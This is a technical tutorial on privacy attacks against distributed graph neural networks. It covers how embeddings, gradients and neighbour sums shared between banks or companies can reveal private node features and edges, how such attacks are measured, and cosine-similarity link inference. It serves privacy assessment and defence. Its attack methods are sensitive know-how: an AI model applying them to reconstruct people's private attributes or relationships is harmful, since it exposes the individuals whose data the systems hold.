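# Reconstructing Private Node Features and Edges from the Messages of Distributed Graph Neural Networks

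## Graph neural networks divided between devices

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, proteins and their interactions, or bank accounts and the payments between them. It computes a vector for each member of the network from the attributes of that member and its neighbours, and another model uses these vectors to classify members or predict missing links. Often no single organisation holds the whole network. Several organisations can still train or run one model together if each keeps its records and sends only numbers computed from them. Much of the appeal of this approach is that it seems to protect privacy, but the numbers depend on the records, so someone who receives them can sometimes reconstruct a person's private attributes or the list of people that person deals with. Success depends heavily on which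 numbers are sent and what the receiver already knows.

Banks that look for money laundering are one example. A launderer can pass money around a circle of accounts at different banks, and each bank sees only its own part. *Provably Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Graph Neural Networks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method designed with this situation in mind and tests it on synthetic interbank data. When money moves between two banks in this set-up, both record the time and amount, but each keeps its own customer's information private.

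Each account is a node in the graph, and a payment relation between two accounts is an edge. A node's features are a vector of private attributes, such as a customer's deposits and income, and these vectors are the rows of the matrix $X$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node; the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker may try to reconstruct $X$, $A$, or both.

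### One layer by hand

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the version of the model that most later work takes as its reference point. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Row $i$ of $H^{(l)}$ is the embedding of node $i$ at layer $l$, and $H^{(0)} = X$, the node features. All nodes share the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$, which training adjusts. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix plus the identity matrix, so each node counts as its own neighbour. $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $\tilde{A}$, so $\tilde{D}_{ii}$ is the number of neighbours of node $i$ plus one. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately; a common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Multiplication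 by $\hat{A}$ is the aggregation step, which combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours. The entry of $\hat{A}$ for a linked pair is $1/\sqrt{\tilde{D}_{ii}\tilde{D}_{jj}}$, so a neighbour with many links contributes less.

Take three accounts, with an edge between 1 and 2 and another between 2 and 3. Accounts 1 and 2 are at bank A, account 3 is at bank B. The node features are the number of large cash deposits last month and the age of the account in years, and the weights are 1 and −1, so deposits push the result up and age pulls it down. The row sums of $\tilde{A}$ are 2, 3 and 2, which gives

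$$\tilde{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.500&0.408&0\\0.408&0.333&0.408\\0&0.408&0.500\end{pmatrix}.$$

| Account | Node features | Features times weights | Aggregation | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.500·3 + 0.408·(−2) = 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0, 2) | −2 | 0.408·3 + 0.333·(−2) + 0.408·1 = 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.408·(−2) + 0.500·1 = −0.32 | 0 |

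A second layer would repeat the calculation on the last column with new weights. Account 1's new embedding would then include information about account 3, two steps away, because account 2's embedding already includes it. With $k$ layers, a node's embedding can include information about nodes up to $k$ steps away.

Other designs change the aggregation. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) proposed GraphSAGE, which aggregates over a random sample of each node's neighbours and concatenates the result with the node's own vector instead of blending the two. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model that learns how much weight to give each neighbour from the vectors of the two nodes, whereas Kipf and Welling's formula fixes the weight by counting links.

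### What each party keeps and what it sends

In most arrangements, clients hold private data and a server coordinates training or runs part of the model. The arrangements differ in how they divide the data and the model.

In horizontal federated graph learning, the clients hold different nodes or different graphs with the same kinds of features. *A Comprehensive Data-centric Overview of Federated Graph Learning* (2025) gives the example of subgraphs from separate regions. Another example would be laboratories that each own a collection of protein graphs. The server sends the current model parameters to the clients. Each client computes the loss (the measure of the model's error) on its own data and sends back either updated parameters or a weight gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to the parameters. The server averages what it receives and starts the next round. Node features,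 edges and labels stay with the client. At least after a single plain gradient step, it matters little to an observer which of the two the client sends, because anyone who knows the starting parameters and the step size can compute the gradient from the updated parameters.

This is straightforward when every client has complete graphs. When the clients hold pieces of one larger graph, some edges connect nodes held by different clients. These are called cross-client edges, and the nodes at their ends are called boundary nodes. The survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) distinguishes two ways of handling them. In one, isolated inference, each client ignores the cross-client edges and computes only with its own data. No embeddings leave the client, but accuracy falls. In the example above, without the edge from account 2 to account 3, bank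 A gets 0.50 for both of its accounts, although the full graph separates them (0.68 and 0.97).

In collaborative inference, clients exchange embeddings so that each can aggregate over neighbours held by others. In Bourgerie and colleagues' scheme, each client sends the server the current embeddings of its boundary nodes before every layer and requests those of the other clients' boundary nodes. The server stores the embeddings and passes them on, so both the server and the neighbouring client see them. At the end of the forward computation, each client also sends the final embeddings of all its nodes, including those far from any boundary. The first exchange takes place before any aggregation, so each vector describes only one person. The scheme encodes the features beforehand, but Kipf and Welling's network has no such encoder, and a bank that followed the same steps with it would send out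 customers' raw attributes.

Exchanging embeddings at every step is also slow. Guo and colleagues let each client keep a running average of its nodes' embeddings and share it only occasionally. Between exchanges, the neighbouring client uses the last copy it received. Their method needs on the order of $T^{3/4}$ exchanges for $T$ training steps, or about 1,000 for 10,000 steps, ignoring constants. The clients send parameters and a running gradient estimate along with the embeddings, so an observer at the server gets several kinds of message about the same customers.

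In vertical federated graph learning, the parties instead hold different data about the same nodes. *Link Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Graph Learning*, by Zari, Xu and colleagues, describes a social network company that holds the graph of its users, a second company that holds other attributes of the same users, and a server that holds the labels. They train a model together to improve advertising recommendations. The social network company runs a graph neural network on its graph, and the second company runs an ordinary neural network on its attributes. Both send one embedding per user to the server, which combines the embeddings to predict the labels and computes the loss. The server then returns to each company the cut-layer gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each embedding that the company sent. The edges stay with the social network company and the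 labels stay on the server. The second company has no graph, but it helps train a model that depends on one and receives a gradient for every user in each training batch.

Split learning is the more general idea of cutting one neural network in two. *Decoupled Split Learning via Auxiliary Loss* (2026) defines the usual form, in which the client runs layers 1 to $L_c$, the server runs the rest, and layer $L_c$ is the cut layer. The client sends embeddings to the server and receives cut-layer gradients back, as in the vertical case. Split learning arrangements differ in who holds the labels, which matters for privacy. In the basic form, which *DynSL* (2026) also describes, the client sends the labels to the server with the embeddings. *SecureSplit* (2026) uses "split learning" for a vertical arrangement in which only the server has labels to begin with. *ZORRO* (2025) adopts a U-shaped variant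 in which the client also runs the last layers, so the labels stay on the client's device. None of these four works is specifically about graphs. In a graph neural network, any layer that aggregates over neighbours needs the adjacency matrix $A$, so a client that wants to keep its edges private has to do all the aggregation in its own layers or find some way to hide $A$ from the server.

In the last arrangement, the model is already trained. A phone, drone or sensor runs part of it, and a nearby, stronger computer called an edge server runs the rest. "Edge" here means the edge of the communication network, not of the graph. The purpose of the split is speed. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCoDE*, report that a popular graph model for three-dimensional scans processes fewer than 0.3 frames per second on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a small hobby computer, while applications typically need more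 than 30. The raw input can stay on the device, and no gradients are sent back. The two machines exchange node features or embeddings and, depending on where the model is cut, the graph structure. The scan model builds its own graph by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, so a cut directly after that step means sending the edges too. GCoDE automatically searches for good places to cut, possibly several in one network, based on accuracy, delay and energy use. It doesn't consider privacy, so a cut that is good for speed may well be bad for the privacy of the people whose data the model processes.

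### Several people in one message

Engineers developed most federated learning methods for data that come as separate samples, such as images and text. With a fixed trained model, a photograph's embedding depends only on that photograph, and a client can normally compute it alone. A leaked embedding is then a privacy problem for the people in that photograph.

A node's embedding, by contrast, depends on more than that node's own record. If account 2 had made one cash deposit instead of none, account 1's embedding would rise from 0.68 to 1.09, though nothing about account 1 had changed. If account 2 still had no deposits but its edge to account 3 did not exist, account 1's embedding would fall to 0.50, because account 2 would have fewer neighbours and the formula would give its vector more weight. This happens after a single layer, even though account 1 has no link to account 3. The number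 that bank A computes for account 1 therefore carries information about account 2's deposits and about whom account 2 deals with. If account 1's owner consented to share that number, the consent would not cover this information about account 2.

Mixing both helps and hinders an attacker. It spreads traces of each person over many messages, and since linked nodes share part of their inputs, their embeddings tend to resemble each other, which is a clue to the edges. But it also makes individual values harder to recover. Many combinations of deposits and account ages would give 0.68, and an observer who sees account 3's value of exactly 0 cannot tell which negative number it replaced. Bourgerie and colleagues count boundary embeddings as an attack surface for both features and structure. How much an observer can extract varies with the message, so one has to measure it for each kind (the next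 section lists the messages and who sees them).

### Attackers and differential privacy

Zari and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious attacker, a client or server that follows the protocol and alters neither the data nor any message, but analyses everything it receives. At bank A, this could be an employee who saves the embeddings that arrive from bank B and studies them later. Nothing in the running of the system reveals such an attacker, so the threat is worth taking seriously even among partners who trust each other to follow the protocol.

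An active attacker also alters data or messages. Zari and colleagues mention earlier attacks that change node features or insert new nodes and then observe how the outputs change. Bank A's employee might change the recorded deposits of account 2 and look for accounts whose embeddings change. Active attacks can expose more, but the attacker must be able to interfere and risks being detected. Results against one type of attacker don't carry over to the other, so a system that withstands passive analysis may still fail against active probing.

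Differential privacy is a guarantee that does not depend on guessing the attacker's method. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, usually added noise, that turns a graph into everything the attacker gets to see. In the form that D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of private graph release, give for data in general, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

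$$\Pr[M(G) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of neighbouring graphs $G$ and $G'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs. In plain words, whatever the attacker sees would have been almost as likely if the protected item had been absent. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.11, apart from the small allowance $\delta$ (often about $10^{-5}$); with $\varepsilon = 5$ the factor can reach 148, which is not much of a promise. A later section deals with how to choose the noise and add up the losses over many messages.

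What the guarantee protects depends on which graphs count as neighbouring. Under edge-level differential privacy, neighbouring graphs have the same nodes and features and differ in exactly one edge, so the guarantee covers the existence of a single relationship. Under node-level differential privacy, they differ in one node together with its features and all its edges. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) uses this stronger version because, when nodes are people, it covers all of a person's features and relationships. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) notes that node-level privacy implies edge-level privacy but not the reverse. For example, if a system guarantees $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each edge (with $\delta = 0$), the guarantee for all the edges of a customer with 100 payment partners weakens to $\varepsilon = 10$, which allows the probability of an output to differ by a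 factor of about 22,000. The edge-level guarantee does not protect the customer's node features.

Node-level privacy requires more noise than edge-level privacy because the noise has to cover the worst case. Removing an edge changes a graph's edge count by one, while removing a node can change it by nearly the number of nodes. D'Silva and colleagues find that most methods in their survey provide only edge-level privacy. The meaning of "node-level" also needs checking, since *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) uses it for graphs that differ only in the edges of one node, a definition that doesn't cover that node's features.

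Even a correct edge-level guarantee may protect less than people expect. The definition compares graphs that differ in only one edge, but relationships in real networks come in clusters. D'Silva and colleagues cite simulations of two separate communities in which a first link between them makes further links likely. An attacker who notices the later links can infer the first one, even though the noise hides each single link as the guarantee requires. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* likewise reports that edge-level methods fail to protect the overall structure of a training graph.

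## Listing who sees each message and measuring what it gives away

The first step in assessing a distributed graph model is to list every message that leaves a party, who receives it and how often. The list should also include what each receiver already knows, because an embedding that is nearly useless to one receiver can reveal a lot to another. The table below covers the arrangements described in the previous section. A real system will use only some of them, and the last column describes a typical receiver, so an assessor has to check it against the actual protocol.

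| Message | Receiver | How often | What the receiver typically knows already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-node embedding (horizontal) | Server, then the neighbouring client | Every layer of every round | Model weights; the client also knows its own nodes and the cross-client edges |
| Per-node embedding (vertical or split) | Server, often the label holder | Every batch that includes the node | Node identities, labels, weights of the later layers |
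| Neighbour sum | Neighbouring client | Whenever the vectors in the sum change | Model weights, its own features, edges and labels |
| Cut-layer gradient | The party that sent the embedding | Every training batch | Its own data and the weights of its own layers |
| Weight gradient or updated parameters | Server | Every round | Model weights, meaning and range of each feature |
| Shared neighbour generator | Other clients, sometimes the server | While the clients train it | The generator's weights, its own subgraph |
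| Final prediction | Anyone with permission to query the model | Every query | Node identities, perhaps some features or edges |

A neighbour sum adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, so a client can aggregate them without receiving each one. A neighbour generator is a model that produces plausible features for neighbours missing from a client's subgraph because another client holds them. Clients that share a generator can fill the gaps in their subgraphs without exchanging embeddings in every round, but the generator learns from real neighbours and so may retain information about them.

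The "how often" column matters because repeated messages give an observer many views of the same person, each computed with slightly different weights. In the scheme that Bourgerie and colleagues describe, the server of a two-layer network receives two intermediate embeddings and one final embedding of each boundary node per round, or 300 vectors over 100 rounds of training. The neighbouring client can request 200 of them. Isolated inference removes the exchange between clients, but in the survey's algorithm the clients still send final embeddings to the server, so it's worth checking whether a system advertised as using isolated inference does the same. The survey also cites attacks that infer whether a particular node or edge was in the training data.

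A privacy analysis may also cover only one receiver. *DG-CoLearn* (2026), a method for graphs that change over time, analyses a client that receives neighbour sums for its boundary nodes and tries to reconstruct another client's subgraph. The attacker in this analysis has its own subgraph, features and labels as well as the global model weights, and the conclusion is that this isn't enough. But the analysis assumes a trusted server, so the conclusion doesn't cover a curious employee there. (A sum over a single neighbour is also just that neighbour's vector, a problem for a later section.)

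An eavesdropper is an outsider who copies traffic between the parties. If the parties encrypt their connections properly, the eavesdropper learns little beyond the size and timing of messages. On an unencrypted connection, the eavesdropper sees everything sent, including any model weights that the server broadcasts. Encryption in transit does not limit what the intended receiver can read, and that receiver is the main concern here.

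An assessor should regroup the completed table by receiver, because one party may get several kinds of message about the same people and can analyse them together. If two parties might collude, the assessor should group their rows together too.

### How prior knowledge changes the result

Papers on these attacks differ a lot in what they assume about the receiver. *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a deliberately weak attacker, such as the second party in vertical learning, who knows which nodes exist and receives their embeddings but has neither the features nor the model weights. *GRAIN* (Drencheva, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), an attack on weight gradients, assumes that the server knows the weights and the meaning, range and scaling of every feature. This seems fair, since someone has to make sure that all clients encode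 their data the same way.

*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (2020) varied what the attacker knows. The attacker always sees the model's predictions for each node and may also have any or all of the node features, some of the edges, and an auxiliary graph (a separate graph for training an attack model), which gives eight combinations. The paper scores the attacks by AUC, the chance that a random true edge scores above a random non-edge, so guessing gives 0.5. On ENZYMES, a chemical dataset, an attack that compared predictions alone reached 0.635, and an attacker who also knew half of the edges reached 0.882. On Citeseer, a citation network, predictions alone already gave 0.959, and knowing half of the edges raised this only to 0.973.

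The attacker with all three kinds of knowledge often scored lower than the one without the auxiliary graph, because the attack had to drop inputs whose dimensions differed between the two graphs. A real attacker would ignore an auxiliary graph that didn't help, so the score for a given receiver should be the highest among all attacks that use only what that receiver knows.

### Measures for edges, features and whole graphs

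An edge attack gives every pair of nodes a score and names as edges the pairs that score above some threshold. Let $TP$ be the number of true edges it names, $FP$ the number of non-edges it names, $FN$ the number of true edges it misses and $TN$ the number of non-edges it correctly leaves out. Then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}.$$

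Recall is the share of real edges that the attacker finds. Precision is the share of the attacker's claimed edges that are real, which is what matters to someone acting on those claims. AUC summarises the ranking over all thresholds, so a researcher can report it without choosing one, but an actual attacker has to choose. In *LinkTeller* (2021), the attacker estimates the graph's density (the share of all pairs that are edges) and names the corresponding number of top-scoring pairs as edges.

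For numerical node features, the usual measure is the mean squared error. If $\hat{X}$ is the reconstruction of a feature matrix with $n$ nodes and $d$ features, it is

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\hat{X}_{ij}-X_{ij}\right)^2 .$$

Mean squared error is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the units, so an error in income measured in euros will swamp an error in age. Even after rescaling, a low error may not show that an attack works. Guessing the population average for every person gives an error equal to the feature's variance, and an attack has to do better than that. The error is even more misleading for sparse yes-or-no features. Each paper in the citation network Cora has 1,433 features, most of them zero. For a paper with 20 ones, an attack that always predicts zero finds none of them, yet it gets 98.6% of the features right and has a mean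 squared error of 0.014.

For whole graphs, the strictest measure is the exact-match rate, the share of graphs for which the attack gets every node feature and every edge right. The order of the nodes shouldn't matter. A reconstructed molecule with one wrong atom counts as a complete failure, although a chemist might learn nearly everything from it. Drencheva and colleagues therefore also use a partial score. On chemical graph classification, their attack reaches up to 75% on the exact measure and 85% on the partial one.

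### Why a good score can mean mostly false alarms

Nearly all pairs of nodes in a real network have no edge between them, which makes the common measures for edge attacks easy to misread. Cora, for example, has 2,708 nodes and 5,278 edges (Olatunji, Hizber et al., 2023, *Does Black-box Attribute Inference Attacks on Graph Neural Networks Constitute Privacy Risk?*). The number of pairs is $2{,}708 \times 2{,}707 / 2$, or about 3.67 million, so only one pair in 694 is an edge.

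Suppose an attack has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, which sounds excellent. It finds 5,014 of the true edges. But 1% of the 3.66 million non-edges is 36,600, so the attacker ends up with a list of about 41,600 supposed edges, of which 12% are real. Now test the same attack on all the edges and an equal number of randomly chosen non-edges:

| Test set | True edges named | False edges named | Precision |
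|---|---|---|---|
| 5,278 edges and 5,278 non-edges | 5,014 | 53 | 99% |
| All 3.67 million pairs | 5,014 | 36,600 | 12% |

The attack hasn't changed, and neither have its recall and false positive rate. If $\pi$ is the share of tested pairs that are edges, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

A balanced test sets $\pi$ to 0.5, while in Cora it is 0.00144. To reach even 50% precision on all of Cora's pairs, this attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.14%.

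The problem gets worse in larger networks, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes while the number of relationships per person stays roughly the same. In a payment network of a million accounts with ten partners each, the same error rates would give a precision below 0.1%.

Balanced tests are common in this literature. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* uses one and defends the choice on the grounds that AUC is insensitive to the imbalance between edges and non-edges. This is correct, but it also means that AUC doesn't show how many non-edges rank above the true edges. At an AUC of 0.99, an average of 1% of non-edges rank above a true edge, which in Cora is about 36,600 non-edges.

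The paper's precision figures do depend on the balance between linked and unlinked pairs. Its method for separating edges from non-edges without training has a precision of 0.788 and a recall of 0.991 on Citeseer, which implies a false positive rate of about 27% on a balanced set. With the same error rates and Cora's edge density, the precision would be around 0.5%. Later work uses similar evaluations: *LinkThief* (2024) also tests on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, and *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) relies on AUC.

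Researchers who predict missing links for legitimate purposes face the same difficulty. *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023), which includes Cora among its sparsest graphs, warns that the large number of non-edges makes a high AUC easy to get, and it focuses on the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure alone may not be enough. In *Link prediction using low-dimensional node embeddings*, Menand and Seshadhri (2024) rank all possible partners for each node, take the top $k$, and divide the number of true partners among them by $k$ or by the node's total number of true partners, whichever is smaller. On a network of bloggers, the method with their highest AUC scored 0.96 on AUC and 0.95 on the area under the precision-recall curve, but averaged only 0.27 on this per-node measure with $k=10$. Another method had an AUC of 0.79 and a per-node score of 0.02.

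These results are for predicting edges the method has not seen. Attacking a graph neural network should be easier, because the embeddings were computed using the edges the attacker is looking for. A per-node measure still suits the privacy question, because it corresponds to how many of the ten partners an attacker would name for a given customer are real.

An attack with 12% precision can still be harmful. As *LinkTeller* notes, random guessing has a precision equal to the density, so 12% on Cora is about 84 times better than chance. The attacker could also name only the highest-scoring pairs, where precision may be much higher, or start from a short list of pairs that were already likely to have an edge. A useful evaluation therefore reports precision and recall at several thresholds on all the pairs the attacker would consider. If there are too many pairs to test, a researcher can estimate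 the false positive rate from a sample and compute the precision with the formula above, although estimating a very low rate requires a large sample.

### What an attacker could guess without the message

Even a precise attack doesn't prove that the message leaked anything, because the attacker may have been able to guess the same facts without it. Linked nodes often have similar features (homophily), so an attacker who knows the features can rank pairs by similarity without looking at any embedding. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* compared this approach with using the model's predictions. The distance between known features identified edges better on six of the eight datasets, and the predictions did better on the other two, both citation networks. For an attacker who already has the features, much of the apparent leakage from the model on the first six datasets may therefore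 just be homophily.

In the same paper, the attacker separates the two by training a reference model on the node features alone and comparing its predictions with those of the graph model. If two nodes are much closer in the graph model's output than in the reference model's, an edge might explain the difference, since the features don't. The paper also includes a baseline for attackers who know part of the graph, which predicts further edges from measures such as the number of neighbours that two nodes share. Most of the attacks beat this baseline.

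Known labels make another strong baseline. Suppose that the seven classes in Cora were equally large and that 80% of edges joined papers of the same class. An attacker who knew only the labels and named every same-class pair as an edge would have an AUC of about 0.83, with a precision of 0.8%. In a vertical arrangement the server holds the labels, so an AUC of 0.83 from its embeddings would be no evidence that the embeddings leaked anything. (A later section covers attacks that use labels more cleverly.)

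For hidden attributes, the natural baseline is imputation, which fills in missing values from known ones. If $v$ is what the attacker knows about a person and $t$ is the hidden attribute, imputation picks the value of $t$ with the highest probability $\Pr[t \mid v]$ in the population. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared this baseline with attacks on models trained on tables of records. Always guessing the most common value beat three of the attacks in three of four settings. Attacks that used only the model's outputs rarely revealed anything that imputation couldn't.

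Attackers who could look inside the model did better, especially when they had little data about the population. In one experiment they tried to pick out Hispanic patients in Texas hospital records, and the table gives the share of their 100 most confident guesses that were correct:

| Population records the attacker has | Imputation | Attack on outputs | Attack on internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
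| 5,000 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Access to the model's internals doubles the success rate with 50 records, but with 5,000 the differences are within the variation between runs. Jayaraman and Evans explain this mostly by what the model reveals about the population rather than about the individuals in its training data. Such leakage can still harm a patient, but removing that patient's record from the training data would not prevent the harm.

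Olatunji and colleagues studied the question on graphs by hiding a sensitive attribute of 100 nodes and comparing attacks with and without access to a trained two-layer graph convolutional network. The simplest attack without the model repeatedly estimates each missing value from the neighbours' values and resets the known values after each pass. The attack with the model starts the same way, then queries the model with the filled-in values. It keeps the value for the node on which the model is most confident and repeats this until no values are missing.

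For yes-or-no attributes, when the attacker knew none of the sensitive values, the attacks without the model did slightly better (by at most 4%). In general, access to predictions reveals no more than imputation does, but there are exceptions. When the attacker knew half of the sensitive values, querying the model beat simple spreading, by 21% on Cora. On PubMed, a citation network with continuous features, the attack that queried the model had the lowest error in every setting, and model outputs also helped on hospital data.

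The negative result is weaker than it looks. Filling in random values did slightly better than a version of the attack that used the model to choose among random values. Olatunji and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has nothing more to leak, but it may equally mean that the model's confidence is a poor guide and that somebody could design a better attack.

More importantly, the result does not apply to shared embeddings. Olatunji and colleagues' attacker feeds guesses into the model and checks how confident the predictions become. In split learning, the server receives a vector that the client computed from the person's actual record, including the true value of the sensitive attribute if the client uses it as an input. Imputation is still the right baseline there, but we have much less reason to expect it to match the attack.

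The assessor trains two attack models with the same prior knowledge and training data, but gives only one of them the message. The difference between their scores on people who are not in the training data estimates what the message adds. This estimate is too high if the model without the message is poor, and too low if the model with the message is poor.

Imputers for graphs have also improved since 2023. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) infers several sensitive attributes at once without any access to a victim's model. The attacker has the target graph's edges and non-sensitive features, plus an auxiliary graph that includes the sensitive attributes. The attack model learns from the auxiliary graph how the attributes depend on each other and on the neighbours' attributes. It then adapts to the target graph by treating its most confident guesses as true. Song and Palanisamy criticise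 earlier imputation attacks, including those of Olatunji and colleagues, for ignoring much of this dependence. They also note that imputation weakens considerably when the target population differs from the one the attacker knows. They report that their method still works well in that case, though they test it only on graphs with homophily.

In the vertical example from the previous section, the social network company is in much the same position as this attacker. It has its users' graph and some of their features, and it might buy or scrape an auxiliary graph with the attributes the second company holds. If it can infer those attributes before training begins, adding noise to the messages will not protect users from that inference.

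## Recovering edges from node embeddings

In the vertical arrangement, the server receives an embedding for every user but doesn't have the edges, the features or the weights of the layers that produced the embeddings. It can still try to infer which users are linked by looking for pairs of similar embeddings. Aggregation gives linked users some of the same inputs, so their embeddings should point in similar directions. The server can do this while following the normal protocol, and it knows which embedding belongs to which user because the parties have to agree on the users in each batch. Wu and colleagues point out that it can also save the batches and attack the combined collection, during or after training.

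The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

$$\cos(h_u,h_v)=\frac{h_u\cdot h_v}{\|h_u\|\,\|h_v\|},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The attacker computes it for every pair of nodes and names as edges all pairs with a cosine of at least $\tau$. As in *LinkTeller*, the attacker can choose this threshold from an estimate of the graph's density. A poor estimate changes how many pairs the attacker names but leaves their order as it was.

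### A path, a clique and a star

In a graph of four people with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, each person has a one-hot feature vector, with a 1 in that person's own position and zeros elsewhere, so the features contain no information about the edges. One layer that averages each person's vector with those of their neighbours produces the embeddings (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 0, 1/2, 1/2).

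| Pair | Cosine | Edge? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 3–4 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 2–3 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 1–3 | 0.41 | No |
| 2–4 | 0.41 | No |
| 1–4 | 0 | No |

A threshold of 0.5 recovers every edge. The density rule does too, because half of the six pairs are edges, so it selects the top three pairs, which are the three edges.

These cosines follow a simple formula. Let $N[u]$ be the set that contains node $u$ and its neighbours. With one-hot features and one averaging layer,

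$$\cos(h_u,h_v)=\frac{|N[u]\cap N[v]|}{\sqrt{|N[u]|\,|N[v]|}}.$$

Two linked nodes have each other in common, in addition to any neighbours they share. The attack works when this extra overlap, which unlinked nodes lack, is large compared with the size of the neighbourhoods.

The margin between linked and unlinked pairs is small in a tight group. Suppose 20 people are all linked to each other except for one pair. These two share the other 18 people, and each has a neighbourhood of 19, counting themselves, so their cosine is 18/19, or 0.947. Their true links score 0.975, and the links among the other 18 score 1. All the true links still score higher than the unlinked pair, but the margin is only 0.03, compared with 0.26 on the path of four. If this group and the path belong to the same network, no single threshold works for both, because the unlinked pair scores higher than any edge on the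 path.

Hubs cause a worse problem. Suppose a company has 49 customers who have no links to each other. Each customer's cosine with the company is $2/\sqrt{2\cdot 50}$, or 0.2, while two customers have a cosine of 0.5 because the company makes up half of each customer's neighbourhood. The attack therefore ranks all 1,176 pairs of customers above the 49 true edges. This error begins once the company has eight customers. An attacker who suspects a hub can modify the attack to correct for it.

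### Why the features need not be related to the edges

One-hot features are a special case, but random features behave in much the same way. Two random vectors with many coordinates are almost always nearly at right angles, so each person's features act as a tag that hardly overlaps with anyone else's. Wu and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about a linear model with $L$ layers,

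$$H^{(L)}=\left(\tilde D^{-1}\tilde A\right)^{L}XW,$$

which averages over neighbours $L$ times and applies one weight matrix $W$. The graph is random, and each of its $n$ nodes has fewer than $C_1\log n$ neighbours on average. Each node's $d$ features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose also that

$$d\gg (C_2\log n)^{6L+2}\log n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{d/\log n}\ \ge\ 8\,\kappa(W)^2\,(C_2\log n)^{3L},$$

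where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\kappa(W)$ is the condition number of the weights, the ratio between the most and the least that $W$ stretches any direction. Then, with probability at least $1-2/n^2$, there is a threshold at which the attack misses no edge and has

$$\text{false positive rate}\le\frac{(C_2\log n)^{2L}}{n}.$$

The AUC is then at least 1 minus the same quantity. As the graph grows, the bound on the false positive rate goes to zero, so the ranking becomes nearly perfect even though the features don't help predict the edges.

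The theorem restricts $W$ because a matrix that shrinks some directions almost to zero can make different people's tags look alike. (The exact power of $\kappa(W)$ shouldn't be relied on, because the theorem has $\kappa(W)^2$ but the last step of the published proof has $\kappa(W)^4$, which is stricter.) The condition on $d$ is far from practical. For 1,000 nodes and one layer, with $C_2=1$, it requires much more than 36 million features per node. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof, and their experiments succeed with far fewer features.

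The bound on the false positive rate depends on the number of layers $L$ through the exponent $2L$. After $L$ layers, a node's embedding mixes the tags of all nodes within $L$ steps, so the embeddings of two nodes up to $2L$ steps apart can share tags. With a million nodes and $C_2=1$, the bound is 0.02% for one layer and 3.6% for two. For three layers it exceeds 100%, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

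Even the one-layer guarantee allows most of the recovered edges to be wrong. In a network of a million people, a false positive rate of 0.02% allows about 190 wrong partners per person, while the theorem assumes at most about 14 real ones (again with constants of 1). The guaranteed precision would be only about 7%, even with an AUC of at least 0.9998. This is the worst case for a threshold low enough to catch every edge. An attacker willing to miss some edges may get much higher precision with a higher threshold.

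Wu and colleagues tested the theory on random graphs of 100, 500 and 1,000 nodes in which each pair was linked with probability $\log n/n$. They varied the number of features from 4 to 2,048 and the number of layers from 1 to 10. The attack recovered nearly all edges only when the embeddings were wide and the network shallow, and the number of features mattered more than the depth. Adding features to such a system can therefore expose more edges, even if the features are unrelated to which nodes are linked.

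### Dense groups hide individual edges

The opposite case is a network made up of dense communities. A stochastic block model divides the nodes into $K$ groups of equal size and links two nodes with probability $p$ if they are in the same group and $q$ if they are not. If $p$ stays fixed as the graph grows, each node has more neighbours within its group. The nodes in a group then average over large, similar sets of neighbours, as in the clique, so a single edge has little effect on their embeddings.

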